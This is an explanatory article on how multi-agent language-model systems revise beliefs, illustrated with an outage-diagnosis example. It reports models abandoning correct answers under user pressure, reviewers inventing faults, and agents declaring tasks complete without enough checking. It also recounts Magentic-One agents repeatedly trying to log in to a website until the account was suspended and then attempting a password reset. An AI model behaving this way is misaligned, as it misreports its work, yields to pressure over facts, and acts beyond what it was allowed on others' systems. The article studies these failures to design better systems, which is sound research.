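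On arithmetic problems where they knew the right answers, two Anthropic models responded to challenges in opposite ways. Under most of the civil challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculation again in 70% to 91% of replies, up from 15% without a challenge, and 85% to 94% of those recalculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion with fair confidence, it abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Although both models have substantial flip rates, a challenge from another agent would improve Sonnet's diagnosis and worsen Haiku's.

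The form of the challenge also mattered. On moral questions, some challenges asserted the opposite verdict and others disputed the answer without offering another. The ranking of models by how much they moved under one form had almost exactly zero correlation with the ranking under the other. GPT-5-mini's flip rate rose by 38 points when the user asserted the opposite and by only 5 when the user disputed the answer. For Haiku, the rises were 13 and 22 points. A team that tests its agents with one style of objection therefore learns little about how they will respond to the other.

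An opposing opinion also had a much larger effect, by about 40 points, when a model's own repeated answers to a question were divided than when they all agreed. A triage agent that blames the database in seven runs out of ten is well within the divided group. An unsupported objection from another agent is therefore most likely to sway it in such cases, which are also the ones where the team needs evidence.

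### Why the findings differ

Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched when they know a lot about the subject and receive no data, and over-react when they receive weak data. Their experiment partly tests this, because removing the chemical names took away much of the models' prior knowledge. The models still over-reacted, so receiving data seems to matter more than how much background knowledge they have.

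The strength of the evidence may also matter. Akke and colleagues cite experiments with drawn cards in which people over-reacted to weak signals and under-reacted to strong ones, and language models also over-reacted to weak signals. Nemotron's failure to accept an answer it was shown would fit the human under-reaction to strong signals. But the other three models mostly accepted the answer, so differences between models matter at least as much. Social pressure, which is unrelated to the facts, can also move a model towards the user's wrong answer or towards a useful recalculation.

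Nobody has yet varied all of these conditions with the same models, and the studies measure different things. Some track a belief that a judge infers from text, while others count changed answers. I would not conclude from them that models are stubborn or fickle in general. The outage team could see both problems in one evening if the orchestrator became more confident that the database was at fault by rereading its own notes, and an investigator dropped a sound theory after one strange log line. A team needs to test its own agents on the kind of evidence they handle.

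### Settled agents can be wrong

It would help if an orchestrator could detect when an agent has committed to an answer. Mehta and Datta looked for a sign of this in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They compared these states across the ten runs of each question. When the states were more alike at the fourth step, the runs also varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. The same pattern appeared in two other models, and the first model's correlation reached −0.83 on a second set of questions.

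Much of the link between hidden states and stable behaviour arises because runs that retrieve the same documents end up in similar states and take similar steps. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for this similarity, the hidden states added almost no predictive power. The link also disappeared on the harder half of the questions.

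The hidden states also did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Their average similarity was 0.90 on questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 on those where its runs mostly agreed on a wrong answer, a difference that chance could easily explain. Mehta and Datta also tried to predict from the hidden states whether an individual run was right, and did little better than guessing. The runs that agreed on a wrong answer varied more in length, but their hidden states were just as consistent as those of the correct runs.

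Telling an agent to commit to one strategy did not help either. Mehta and Datta added this instruction after the third step, and the runs varied 28% less than runs with a neutral instruction of the same length. But accuracy was 90.8% with the commitment instruction, 90.2% with the neutral one and 92.3% for the unmodified agent, so the lower variability is not a reason to trust the agent more.

Stability is no evidence of correctness. If ten triage runs read the same alerts and all blame the database, their agreement shows how the model responds to those alerts. One direct test of the network would give the orchestrator more information about the outage.

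### What a second look gains and loses

Language models can become less accurate when asked to check their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, without an answer key, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. Several early papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang, Chen and colleagues showed that some of those gains depended on an answer key. The software stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

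A short calculation shows why accurate models have so much to lose. Let p be the share of choices that are right before revision. The fix rate is the share of wrong choices that revision corrects, and the break rate is the share of right choices that it spoils. Out of N choices, (1 − p)N are wrong and pN are right, so revision adds (1 − p)N × fix rate correct choices and removes pN × break rate. Dividing by N gives:

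net gain = (1 − p) × fix rate − p × break rate

Revision improves accuracy only if the break rate (the share of right answers the reviewer spoils) is below (1 − p) / p × the fix rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects), where p is the pipeline's accuracy before review. If a pipeline diagnoses 95% of incidents correctly and a good reviewer fixes 60% of the errors, the break rate must be below 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.95, or about 3.2%. In 1,000 incidents, this reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 wrong diagnoses, so revision lowers accuracy if it also spoils more than 30 of the 950 right ones.

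Zhang (2026) states the same rule in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* and tests it on 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Asking a model to revise without new evidence lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Two of the results show how much starting accuracy matters.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
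|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Break rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Net gain | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller model changed correct answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, but it still improved overall because it had few correct answers to begin with. To avoid a net loss, the larger model could have changed only about 4.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

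Some of that large gain may not be real correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that, in models with up to about 12 billion parameters, apparent self-correction is mostly reformatting. The first answer is right but is marked wrong because of its format, and the second attempt fixes the format. Llama-3.1-8B is within that size range, and its first score is low enough to suspect that this explains part of its gain.

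Other recent work is more favourable to self-correction than the 2023 title suggests, at least for tasks where checking is easier than solving. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles in which a model must satisfy a list of conditions at the same time. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a solution is easy to check. A second look removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

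On expert-level multiple-choice questions, which are much harder to check, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 points. Based on the counts in Stav and colleagues, it corrected about 16% of its wrong first answers and changed about 27% of its right ones to wrong ones. Its score rose only because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong.

A reviewer can also make answers worse by finding faults that aren't there. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, reports that self-correction made 342 answers worse and improved 233. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a problem that did not exist. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, as the formula predicts.

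Outside evidence can make models much less likely to spoil correct work. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compares models that correct a speech transcript from the text alone with models that can also hear the recording. When models corrected their own drafts from text alone, they spoiled between 12.8% and 31.9% of the error-free ones, depending on the collection of recordings. With the audio, they spoiled 1.0% to 2.6%. Some of these rates rest on few error-free drafts, and the models with audio also repaired slightly fewer errors, so part of the benefit came from changing less. Still, a reviewer that changes less is often better when the original choice is probably right.

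The same reviewer could help the outage team at one stage and harm it at another. Suppose it fixes 60% of wrong diagnoses and spoils 10% of right ones. If it reviews the triage agent's first guess, which is right 70% of the time, it raises accuracy by 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1, or 11 percentage points. If it reviews the diagnosis after further tests have brought accuracy to 95%, it lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. This calculation gives both kinds of change equal weight. If spoiling a right diagnosis is twice as bad as failing to fix a wrong one, the reviewer can spoil only half as large a share of right diagnoses before it does more harm than good.

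One remedy is to send only doubtful cases for revision, since p is lower among them. Zhang tried this with a small program that decides from the first answer whether to ask for a second. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes/no questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised, and 86.0% with selective revision. For Qwen3-Coder on questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the program blocked the useful revisions, so accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Zhang regards these comparisons as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every test was independent of the training data.

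## How can a system record a choice so that it can be withdrawn later?

When an orchestrator drops a diagnosis, it also has to find everything its agents based on that diagnosis. This is hard to do from a transcript because nothing marks which later sentences depend on it. In the 95 failed runs described earlier, no response removed all of the faulty information. In the 1970s, designers of programs that reasoned with explicit rules faced the same problem and solved it by storing each belief with its reasons.

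### Storing the reasons with each belief

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which keeps a justification for every belief that a reasoning program holds. If the program concludes C from A and B, the system records A and B as the justification for C. When the program withdraws A, the system uses this record to find C and checks whether C has another justification. If it doesn't, the system withdraws C too and repeats the check for each belief that depended on C.

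The outage team's record might look like this after the orchestrator withdraws the database diagnosis:

| Entry | Rests on | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests are timing out | Alerts | Kept |
| Some database queries are slow | Database log | Kept |
| Connections are dropping | Network log | Kept |
| The database is at fault | Timeouts and slow queries | Withdrawn |
| Plan: switch to the standby database | Database fault | Withdrawn |
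| Draft notice: "Our database has failed" | Database fault | Withdrawn |
| Plan: postpone tonight's backup | Database fault or, separately, a nearly full disk | Kept |

The team can keep the log findings because they never depended on the diagnosis, even though the investigator found the slow queries while looking for a database fault. It can also keep the backup plan, because there is a second reason for it. Restarting the whole investigation would have discarded all four entries that the team can keep.

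This only works if the entries separate what an agent observed from what it concluded. If the investigator writes "slow queries confirm the database fault" as a single entry, an orchestrator that later withdraws the diagnosis must either delete a real observation or keep a bad conclusion. The record must also prevent circular support. The investigator's confirmation rests partly on the diagnosis, so if it is also recorded as a reason for the diagnosis, the two would still support each other after all the outside evidence had been withdrawn.

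*PACMI* (2026), a paper on the memory of language-model agents, describes a later design by Johan de Kleer (1986) that lets a program hold several sets of assumptions at once. Each belief has a label listing the assumptions under which it holds. The plan to switch databases would hold only under "database fault", but a notice that reads "We are investigating a problem with orders" would hold under both diagnoses. The reporter could send that notice at once, since it would need no correction whichever diagnosis proved right.

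### Giving up as little as possible

A truth maintenance system can trace the consequences of withdrawing a belief, but someone still has to choose which belief to withdraw. Say the orchestrator believes that the database is at fault and that a faulty database answers local queries slowly. A test then shows local queries running at normal speed. To stay consistent, the orchestrator has to drop the diagnosis, drop the general rule (perhaps this fault affects only some queries) or reject the test result, and logic does not determine which.

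The best-known theory of such choices is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Under its principle of minimal change, a reasoner should give up beliefs "only when forced to do so", and then as few as possible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). To accept a claim that conflicts with its beliefs, the reasoner first removes enough of them to resolve the conflict (contraction), then adds the claim (expansion). If several removals would work, it gives up its least entrenched beliefs, those that contribute least to explanation and further inquiry. A general rule that has held in dozens of outages would normally be more entrenched than a diagnosis with a probability of 0.7, so the reasoner would give up the diagnosis first.

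The recovery postulate, a part of the theory that is still disputed, requires that if a reasoner removes a belief and later adds it back, all of its original beliefs return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that she had a child. The reader should accept this, but has no reason to believe in the son or the daughter again. Similarly, if a later test shows that the database was at fault after all, the orchestrator should check the old repair plan before reviving it, because the plan may have assumed a particular kind of fault.

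AGM is hard to implement directly in an agent. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that exact revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The theory also gives little guidance on data structures or on how to obtain the ranking of beliefs it needs. Following recorded links takes much less computation, but it misses any dependency that nobody recorded.

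### Capturing the links

Language-model agents write prose, so their software has to extract the justifications from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested how much this helps. In their main example, an agent verifies a software library before publishing it. The library uses a model signed with a certain key. Many conversations later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, but doesn't mention the library. When the user then asks the agent to publish the library, the agent's memory still contains a record that the library passed verification, which was true when the agent wrote it.

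An agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the objects that had failed in this indirect way. The outage team could make the same mistake. If the investigator records that the network is healthy because a monitoring probe reports no errors, and an engineer later says the probe was misconfigured, the team could still rely on the investigator's record.

The Tether system adds one field to each stored verdict, listing exactly what the verdict depends on. It is easiest to record the reasons when the agent reaches the verdict, because they are usually available then. Before the agent reads a verdict, Tether follows these links through the whole memory. If anything the verdict depends on has failed, Tether presents the verdict as unsettled, which prompts the agent to check it again. Tether doesn't mark the verdict as false, because a verdict can still be true after one of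 the reasons for it has failed.

With Tether, the agent published only 0.3% of the affected objects and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was equally safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether, which gives a rough idea of how many checks selective withdrawal saves. When the agent could instead read its entire memory, it still published 25% of the affected objects, apparently because a model can have all the facts in view and still not connect them.

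Most of these tests used simulated conversations, and the 0.3% result held only when the user stated the dependencies in the same session as the verdict. When the dependencies and the verdict came up in separate sessions, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the affected objects. *PACMI* avoids the problem by using links that annotators supplied, and leaves extracting links from text to future work.

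If nobody recorded a dependency, a system can try to reconstruct it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that leaves a team, misses some changes and then returns. Its method first looks for recent events that might undermine something the agent remembers, then checks each suspect pair of event and memory more carefully. The test cases involve events that undermine a memory without referring to it, such as a change of destination that makes a train recommendation useless. With a Qwen model, TRACE scored 52%, compared with 30% for the best of the methods that used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), but it used about 2.3 times as many. A system that updated its memory after every event did better still on a subset of the cases, but used about four times as many tokens as TRACE. When the updates explicitly replaced old information, TRACE brought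 no consistent gain. Where it is possible, recording a dependency when an agent creates it therefore looks likely to use fewer tokens than reconstructing it later.

### DeepRewind scores a choice before accepting it

Truth maintenance acts after a belief has failed. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) added a step in *DEEPREWIND* that estimates, before the agent commits, how hard the commitment would be to withdraw. They built DeepRewind on Open Deep Research, a public system in which a supervisor sends out researchers to search the web and then writes a report with citations.

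DeepRewind keeps the state of the research as a graph with eight types of node: sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and draft fragments. Labelled links record that one node supports, contradicts or depends on another, or that a draft uses it. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1, and each source has a reliability score. A program multiplies each weight by the reliability of the source, adds up the evidence for and against a claim, and converts the difference into a belief between 0 and 1. With a neutral starting point, totals of 1.5 for the database fault and 0.5 against it give a belief of about 0.73.

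Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a separate language model predicts how the graph would change. Abaskohi and colleagues call this a world model, although it models the agent's own beliefs and plans rather than the outside world. It can predict new claims or drafts, but it cannot invent sources or evidence. DeepRewind then combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

irreversibility = (κ + λ + γ) / 3

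κ measures how sharply the commitment would narrow the hypotheses. It is the fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, divided by the largest entropy possible for that number of hypotheses. Going from 0.7 and 0.3 to certainty about the database gives a κ of 0.88. If the evidence had already raised the database to 0.98, κ would be only 0.14, because a commitment would rule out very little.

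λ is the share of the weighted evidence that contradicts the claim and that a commitment would push aside. In the example, it is 0.5 / 2, or 0.25.

γ is the cost of recovery. DeepRewind counts the plans, drafts and other nodes that would depend on the commitment, charges 3 units for each (1 to retract it and 2 to regenerate it), and divides by a budget of 20. With four dependents, γ is 12 / 20, or 0.6. Seven dependents are enough to reach the maximum of 1.

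The irreversibility score is therefore (0.88 + 0.25 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.58. The last step accounts for the chance that later research would expose a mistake, which the system calls trigger coverage:

risk = irreversibility × (1 − trigger coverage)

DeepRewind accepts the commitment if the risk is at most 0.35. If the investigator is going to test both the database and the network, trigger coverage might be 0.5 and the risk 0.29, so the orchestrator could commit. If the team plans to read only database logs, coverage might be 0.2 and the risk 0.46, so DeepRewind would block the same diagnosis. It also blocks any claim with substantial and nearly balanced evidence on both sides, whatever the risk. An alternative version subtracts the risk from the estimated value of the commitment, but the main experiments used the simple threshold.

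A blocked agent can gather more evidence or reword the claim. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is about to conclude that renewable energy with storage is the best basis for a carbon-free grid. That hypothesis has a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.38 for a mix that includes nuclear power. DeepRewind recommends waiting, and the agent searches for evidence on how storage performs in extreme weather.

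Each accepted commitment has a trigger for reopening it. The trigger fires when sufficiently strong evidence from a reliable source contradicts the claim and belief in the claim falls below 0.5. In the outage, a contradicting finding with a weight and reliability of 0.9 would lower belief in the diagnosis from 0.73 to 0.55, so the diagnosis would stand. A second would lower it to 0.35, and the system would withdraw the diagnosis.

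DeepRewind then retracts the commitment and any justification that served no other purpose. It marks dependent plans and drafts as stale or retracted, and keeps findings that have independent support. A program does this by following the links, without calling a language model. DeepRewind changes an entry's status instead of deleting it. *PACMI* does the same, because an outdated record is still the right answer to a question about the past.

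### What DeepRewind's experiments found

Abaskohi and colleagues tested DeepRewind on DRBench and LiveDRBench, two benchmarks of 100 research tasks each. They used four base models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4 Pro) and ran everything three times. GPT-4o made the predictions in all the main tests. The main measure was recall, the share of insights in a reference list that appeared in the agent's report.

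Recall rose by 3.6 percentage points on average, and precision, the share of the report's insights that matched the list, rose by 3.1 points. Both measures rose for every model on both benchmarks, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. DeepRewind called the world model about five times per task, which added 6.5% to the input tokens, 4.2% to the output tokens and 14% to the running time.

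Recall was still low. GPT-4o's rose from 16.2% to 19.6% on DRBench, and the best result, from GPT-5.4, was 40.3%, which means that even the best reports missed about three in five of the listed insights. Premature commitment can therefore explain only part of what goes wrong in this kind of research.

The researchers also counted premature commitments, which they defined as accepted commitments that later evidence in the same run invalidated. When GPT-4o started from a single hypothesis, the share of its commitments that were premature fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. In another test, the agent ranked five competing hypotheses. The share fell from 46.4% to 20.2% when it had to start from the least plausible one, and from 24.0% to 8.5% when it started from the most plausible one.

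A further test introduced misleading evidence at the start of the run. When this evidence contradicted the hypothesis under investigation, the original system avoided adopting the planted position without independent support in 38.2% of runs, compared with 76.0% for DeepRewind. When the evidence supported the hypothesis, the figures were 43.8% and 72.4%. This experiment is the closest to the outage team's situation, where the first alerts point to the wrong component.

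Removing parts of the system shows where the gains come from. These results are for GPT-4o, with recall on DRBench:

| Version | Recall | Commitments later invalidated |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Rollback without the gate | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Gate without rollback | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Gate and rollback | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Rollback alone hardly changes the last column because the measure counts an invalidated commitment even if the system repairs it. Recall is a fairer comparison. The gate alone raised recall by 2.8 points and rollback alone by 1.6, while adding rollback to the gate gained only another 0.6. Recording the graph without acting on it gained almost nothing. Most of the benefit therefore came from committing more carefully rather than from withdrawing commitments afterwards.

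The fall in premature commitments is less impressive than it looks. The rule that classifies a commitment as premature also triggers rollbacks, and it relies on the same evidence scores that the gate uses to block contested claims, so errors in those scores will affect both the controller and the measure. Some of the fall would also occur even if the later commitments were no more accurate, because only evidence that arrives after a commitment can invalidate it, and committing later leaves less time for such evidence to arrive. The gains in recall and precision are better evidence of improvement, since the reference lists do not depend on DeepRewind's scores.

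Nobody has checked the world model's predictions against what actually happens after a commitment. The benchmarks don't include correct values for κ, γ or trigger coverage. Abaskohi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also chose the best-performing of a few settings without testing widely how much the settings matter. Replacing GPT-4o with three other world models changed recall by less than one point, so the system does not depend on one particular predictor. But one would also expect this result if the details of the predictions mattered little.

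The failed runs show the same weakness as in Tether. If a draft relies on a commitment only implicitly, the graph may not link the two, and rolling back the commitment then leaves the draft in place. For example, in the outage, a notice that tells customers "our storage provider is working on a fix" assumes a database fault without mentioning one.

### Making each change of belief cite its evidence

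DeepRewind calculates beliefs from scores. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) instead lets the agent state its own probability but restricts when the agent can change it. The paper's Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives each hypothesis a permanent entry in a registry, with a probability and a log that the agent can add to but not edit. To change the probability, the agent must attach a piece of evidence and explain the new figure. If the evidence comes from a calculation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the method was sound. The registry accepts a verdict of "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. The agent can shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further, but must give a reason.

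Under these rules, the triage agent could not have declared the database fault established at a probability of 0.7. The investigator's finding of dropped connections would lower the probability to 0.37, as calculated earlier, which is still too high for the fault to count as refuted. A second independent finding of the same strength would lower it to about 0.13, which is low enough. The log would then show which two findings overturned the diagnosis.

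Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. They compared it with an agent that made and revised plans using the same model, GPT-5.5, with three runs each. Of the planning agent's steps that they classified, 83% were tests and none updated a stated belief. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the protocol because the planning agent had no registry to update, although a classifier also looked for updates in the agent's text. With the protocol, confidence in some initially plausible hypotheses fell, from 0.50 to 0.14 for one and from 0.58 to 0.18 for a refined version of it.

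No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was ever overturned. The agent may have reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. We cannot tell from the record which is true, because the agent chose the tests, judged their quality and set the probabilities itself. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest an independent auditor as a next step, which would suit a team that already has several agents. Weaker models also used the protocol poorly. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran its calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

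### Rules that can lose their authority and regain it

The triage agent's 0.7 may rest on a rule from past incidents, such as "when orders time out, restarting the database restores service". Such a rule can mislead the team in many outages, so the system needs to keep a record of it across diagnoses. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps this kind of record for agents that learn how an environment responds to their actions.

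In EvoBelief, each rule states that an action will produce a certain result under certain conditions. A new rule has no authority: the agent may test it but may not base predictions or plans on it. In tasks that repeat, a rule gains authority only after at least two separate episodes involving different objects support it. At least one of these episodes must be independent of any decision the rule influenced, and the event that first suggested the rule is never enough by itself. These requirements guard against the kind of self-confirmation that misled the outage team earlier.

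When a counterexample appears, EvoBelief first narrows the rule to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. For example, if a restart fails during a network outage, EvoBelief might limit the rule to cases where local queries are also slow. If too little evidence remains, EvoBelief removes the rule's authority but keeps its evidence, so that later support can restore that authority. It retires a rule only when repeated counterexamples have left the rule with no support.

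The most relevant test used small grid puzzles in which the agent had to find the key to a locked door. After 20 episodes, a different key began to work without notice. In one type of puzzle, EvoBelief solved 62% of episodes before the switch and 95% after it. In another, it solved 78% before and 82% after. The rates before the switch include early episodes that the agent used for experiments. A matching agent that could not use learned rules solved at most 2% in either type. On new sets of puzzles, EvoBelief solved 69.6% and the matching agent solved 1.3%.

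In these puzzles, a key either opens the door or it doesn't, so two successes can be strong evidence. Success is weaker evidence during an outage, when a restart may appear to work because traffic happened to fall at the same moment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues note that environments with random effects would require statistical tests instead of simple counts, and that experiments on real systems may be costly or impossible to undo.

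### Recording why the alternatives lost

When new evidence overturns a diagnosis, the team needs something to replace it with. Intelligence analysts use a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which lists every hypothesis and compares each piece of evidence with all of them. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour. For the outage, the comparison might look like this:

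| Evidence | Database fault | Network fault |
|---|---|---|
| Requests are timing out | Consistent | Consistent |
| Some database queries are slow | Consistent | Consistent |
| Local queries run at normal speed | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The first two rows fit both hypotheses, so they don't help choose between them. An agent that considers only the database hypothesis would count them as two confirmations. With the full table, the orchestrator can see that only the third row separates the hypotheses, and that it would have to reconsider its choice if that test proved faulty.

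In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adapted the method for an agent that makes the final decision after several others have proposed answers. The agent builds the table, looks for bias in its own assessments, tries to refute its preliminary conclusion, and writes a report that includes its reasons for rejecting each alternative. The researchers tested these instructions with five models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 65.9% for a single agent, about 66% for voting, and 67.9% when the same model made the final decision with the instructions. For GPT-4, the strongest of the five, the instructions reduced accuracy on the hardest set from 69.0% to 64.2%.

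A smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained in the method averaged 77.5%, but that figure reflects both the method and training on similar questions. Rigid use of the table did not help. A model that completed only the first stage of training, which rewarded it for following the procedure strictly, scored 49.4% on the hardest set, compared with 65.2% for a model that also learned to work without the full instructions. The tests measured only the agent's first decision and gave it no evidence afterwards, so they do not show whether recording rejected alternatives makes a wrong choice easier to reverse.

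## What should trigger a revision?

An orchestrator with a good record of its diagnosis can withdraw it cleanly, but it still has to decide when to reconsider. If it waits too long, the repair agent spends the outage working on a healthy database, but if it reconsiders too readily, it can abandon a sound diagnosis because of one odd log line.

Triggers differ in what they observe, so each misses different errors.

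| Trigger | Example in the outage | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed action | The database restart returns an error | Wrong diagnoses whose repairs run without errors | Little to detect, but brief faults cause false alarms |
| Lack of progress | Three repairs in a row leave orders down | Steady work on the wrong problem | Regular progress checks, and the time lost before it fires |
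| A contradiction with a stored claim | Local queries run at normal speed | Evidence that weakens a claim without contradicting it | Comparing each new result with the stored claims |
| A belief below a threshold | The probability of a database fault falls below 0.35 | Causes that nobody listed | Estimating probabilities well enough to act on them |
| A schedule | The team reviews the diagnosis every ten minutes | Anything that happens between reviews | Reviews with nothing new to consider |
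| A request by a person | An engineer asks for a network check | Errors that no person has noticed | The person's time |

A team needs more than one kind of trigger. Failed actions are the easiest to detect, but they reveal little about whether the diagnosis is right. A restart command can succeed while the shop stays offline, or fail because of an expired password that has nothing to do with the outage. Contradictions and falling beliefs can expose a wrong diagnosis before the repair agent changes anything, but only if some agent compares the evidence with the diagnosis. In the 95 failed runs described earlier, agents usually had contradicting evidence in the log but didn't use it.

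A trigger should reopen a question without settling it. This matters most when the trigger is a person's comment, since some models abandon correct answers when a user contradicts them. If an engineer writes "I think it's the network", the orchestrator should order a network test rather than adopt the engineer's diagnosis.

### Magentic-One counts stalls

Magentic-One, a Microsoft system that produced some of those failed runs, has a progress trigger. As Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, explain, its orchestrator works in two loops. In the outer loop it writes a task ledger, which lists the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up or work out, and its educated guesses. It then writes a plan. In the inner loop, before assigning each step, it fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

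- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

The orchestrator adds one to a stall counter whenever it finds repetition or a lack of progress. In the experiments, once the counter went above 2, the orchestrator returned to the outer loop, considered what had gone wrong and what it had learned, updated its facts and guesses, and revised the plan. Every agent cleared its context before starting on the new plan.

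In the outage team, the task ledger would list the database diagnosis as an educated guess. If the orchestrator counts each of the three failed database repairs from the earlier example as a stall, the counter reaches 3 after the third repair and the orchestrator reopens the ledger. But each repair also completes a step of the plan, so the orchestrator might count all three as progress. The investigator's discovery of dropped connections would not change the counter, because finding something in a log looks like progress.

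When the counter fires, the orchestrator can change the diagnosis, but no rule requires it to. It may write a new plan based on the old guess, much as agents in the 95 failed runs responded to flagged errors without fully removing them. Clearing the contexts probably helps the other agents, since a model changes its answer more readily when it cannot see its first one. But the reset does not clear the ledger, so any wrong guess the orchestrator leaves there remains.

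Fourney and colleagues tested the ledgers on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. Performance fell by 31% when they switched to a simpler orchestrator that only chose which agent should act next. That orchestrator also lacked a plan and gave the agents no explicit instructions, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from losing the stall counter.

Their analysis of the logs suggests the counter left much of the problem unsolved. The agents' most common fault was still repeating failing actions without changing their approach. The next most common was marking a task complete without enough checking, which ends the run before a progress trigger can fire. These results come from models released in 2024. A newer model may judge progress better, but evidence that arrives while work appears to be going well would still not affect the counter.

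Relying on a stall counter also means assuming that a few more attempts will do no harm. During development, Magentic-One's agents tried to log in to a misconfigured website so often that it temporarily suspended the account, and they then tried to reset the password. The number of attempts a team allows should depend on how much harm each one could do.

A later system, *Magentic-UI* (2025), uses its progress ledger to check whether the plan needs replacing, and the user must approve any new plan. For example, an engineer could reject a plan that proposes a third database repair and ask about the network. But the user gets this chance only if the orchestrator detects that it needs to replan.

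### How much evidence justifies a change?

A belief trigger needs a threshold, which should depend on the costs of being wrong and of changing course. Suppose that acting on the wrong diagnosis costs the shop 10 units, and that switching from the database repair to a network repair costs 3. Let q be the probability that the network is at fault. The expected costs are:

keep the database diagnosis: 10q

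switch to the network: 3 + 10(1 − q)

Switching is cheaper when 10q is greater than 13 − 10q, which means when q is above 0.65.

The investigator now finds two logs. The first is three times as likely under a network fault as under a database fault, so the odds of a network fault rise from 0.3 / 0.7 to 0.9 / 0.7, a probability of 0.56. The second log is twice as likely under a network fault and independent of the first, so it doubles the odds and raises the probability to 0.72.

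| | Probability of a network fault | Expected cost of keeping the diagnosis | Expected cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the logs | 0.30 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| After the first log | 0.56 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| After the second log | 0.72 | 7.2 | 5.8 |

The orchestrator should switch only after the second log. After the first, the network is already the more likely cause, but not by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of switching.

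With two hypotheses, the general threshold is:

1/2 + switching cost / (2 × cost of a wrong diagnosis)

If switching carries no penalty, the threshold is 0.5, the level at which DeepRewind's stored triggers reopen a commitment. If the repair agent is halfway through a restore and the penalty for switching is 6, the threshold rises to 0.8 and the two logs are no longer enough. If the penalty for switching equals the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, only certainty would justify a switch. A fixed threshold will therefore be too low for some decisions and too high for others. The formula also leaves out the chance of switching back, which a later section covers.

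The result depends heavily on whether the logs are independent. Suppose both come from one network sensor that writes each reading to two files. The second log adds no evidence, so the probability of a network fault stays at 0.56 and the orchestrator should keep the database diagnosis. If it counts the reading twice, it will calculate 0.72 and switch, which has an expected loss 1.75 units higher than keeping the database diagnosis.

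The same arithmetic shows whether another log is worth reading before the orchestrator decides. Suppose that, after the first log, the second pattern appears in 80% of network faults and 40% of database faults. The probability that the investigator finds it is about 0.63, and the orchestrator then switches at an expected cost of 5.8. If the pattern is absent, the probability of a network fault falls to 0.30, and keeping the diagnosis has an expected cost of 3.0. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 4.75, compared with about 5.63 for deciding immediately. Reading the log is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.88 units, including the orders lost while the investigator reads.

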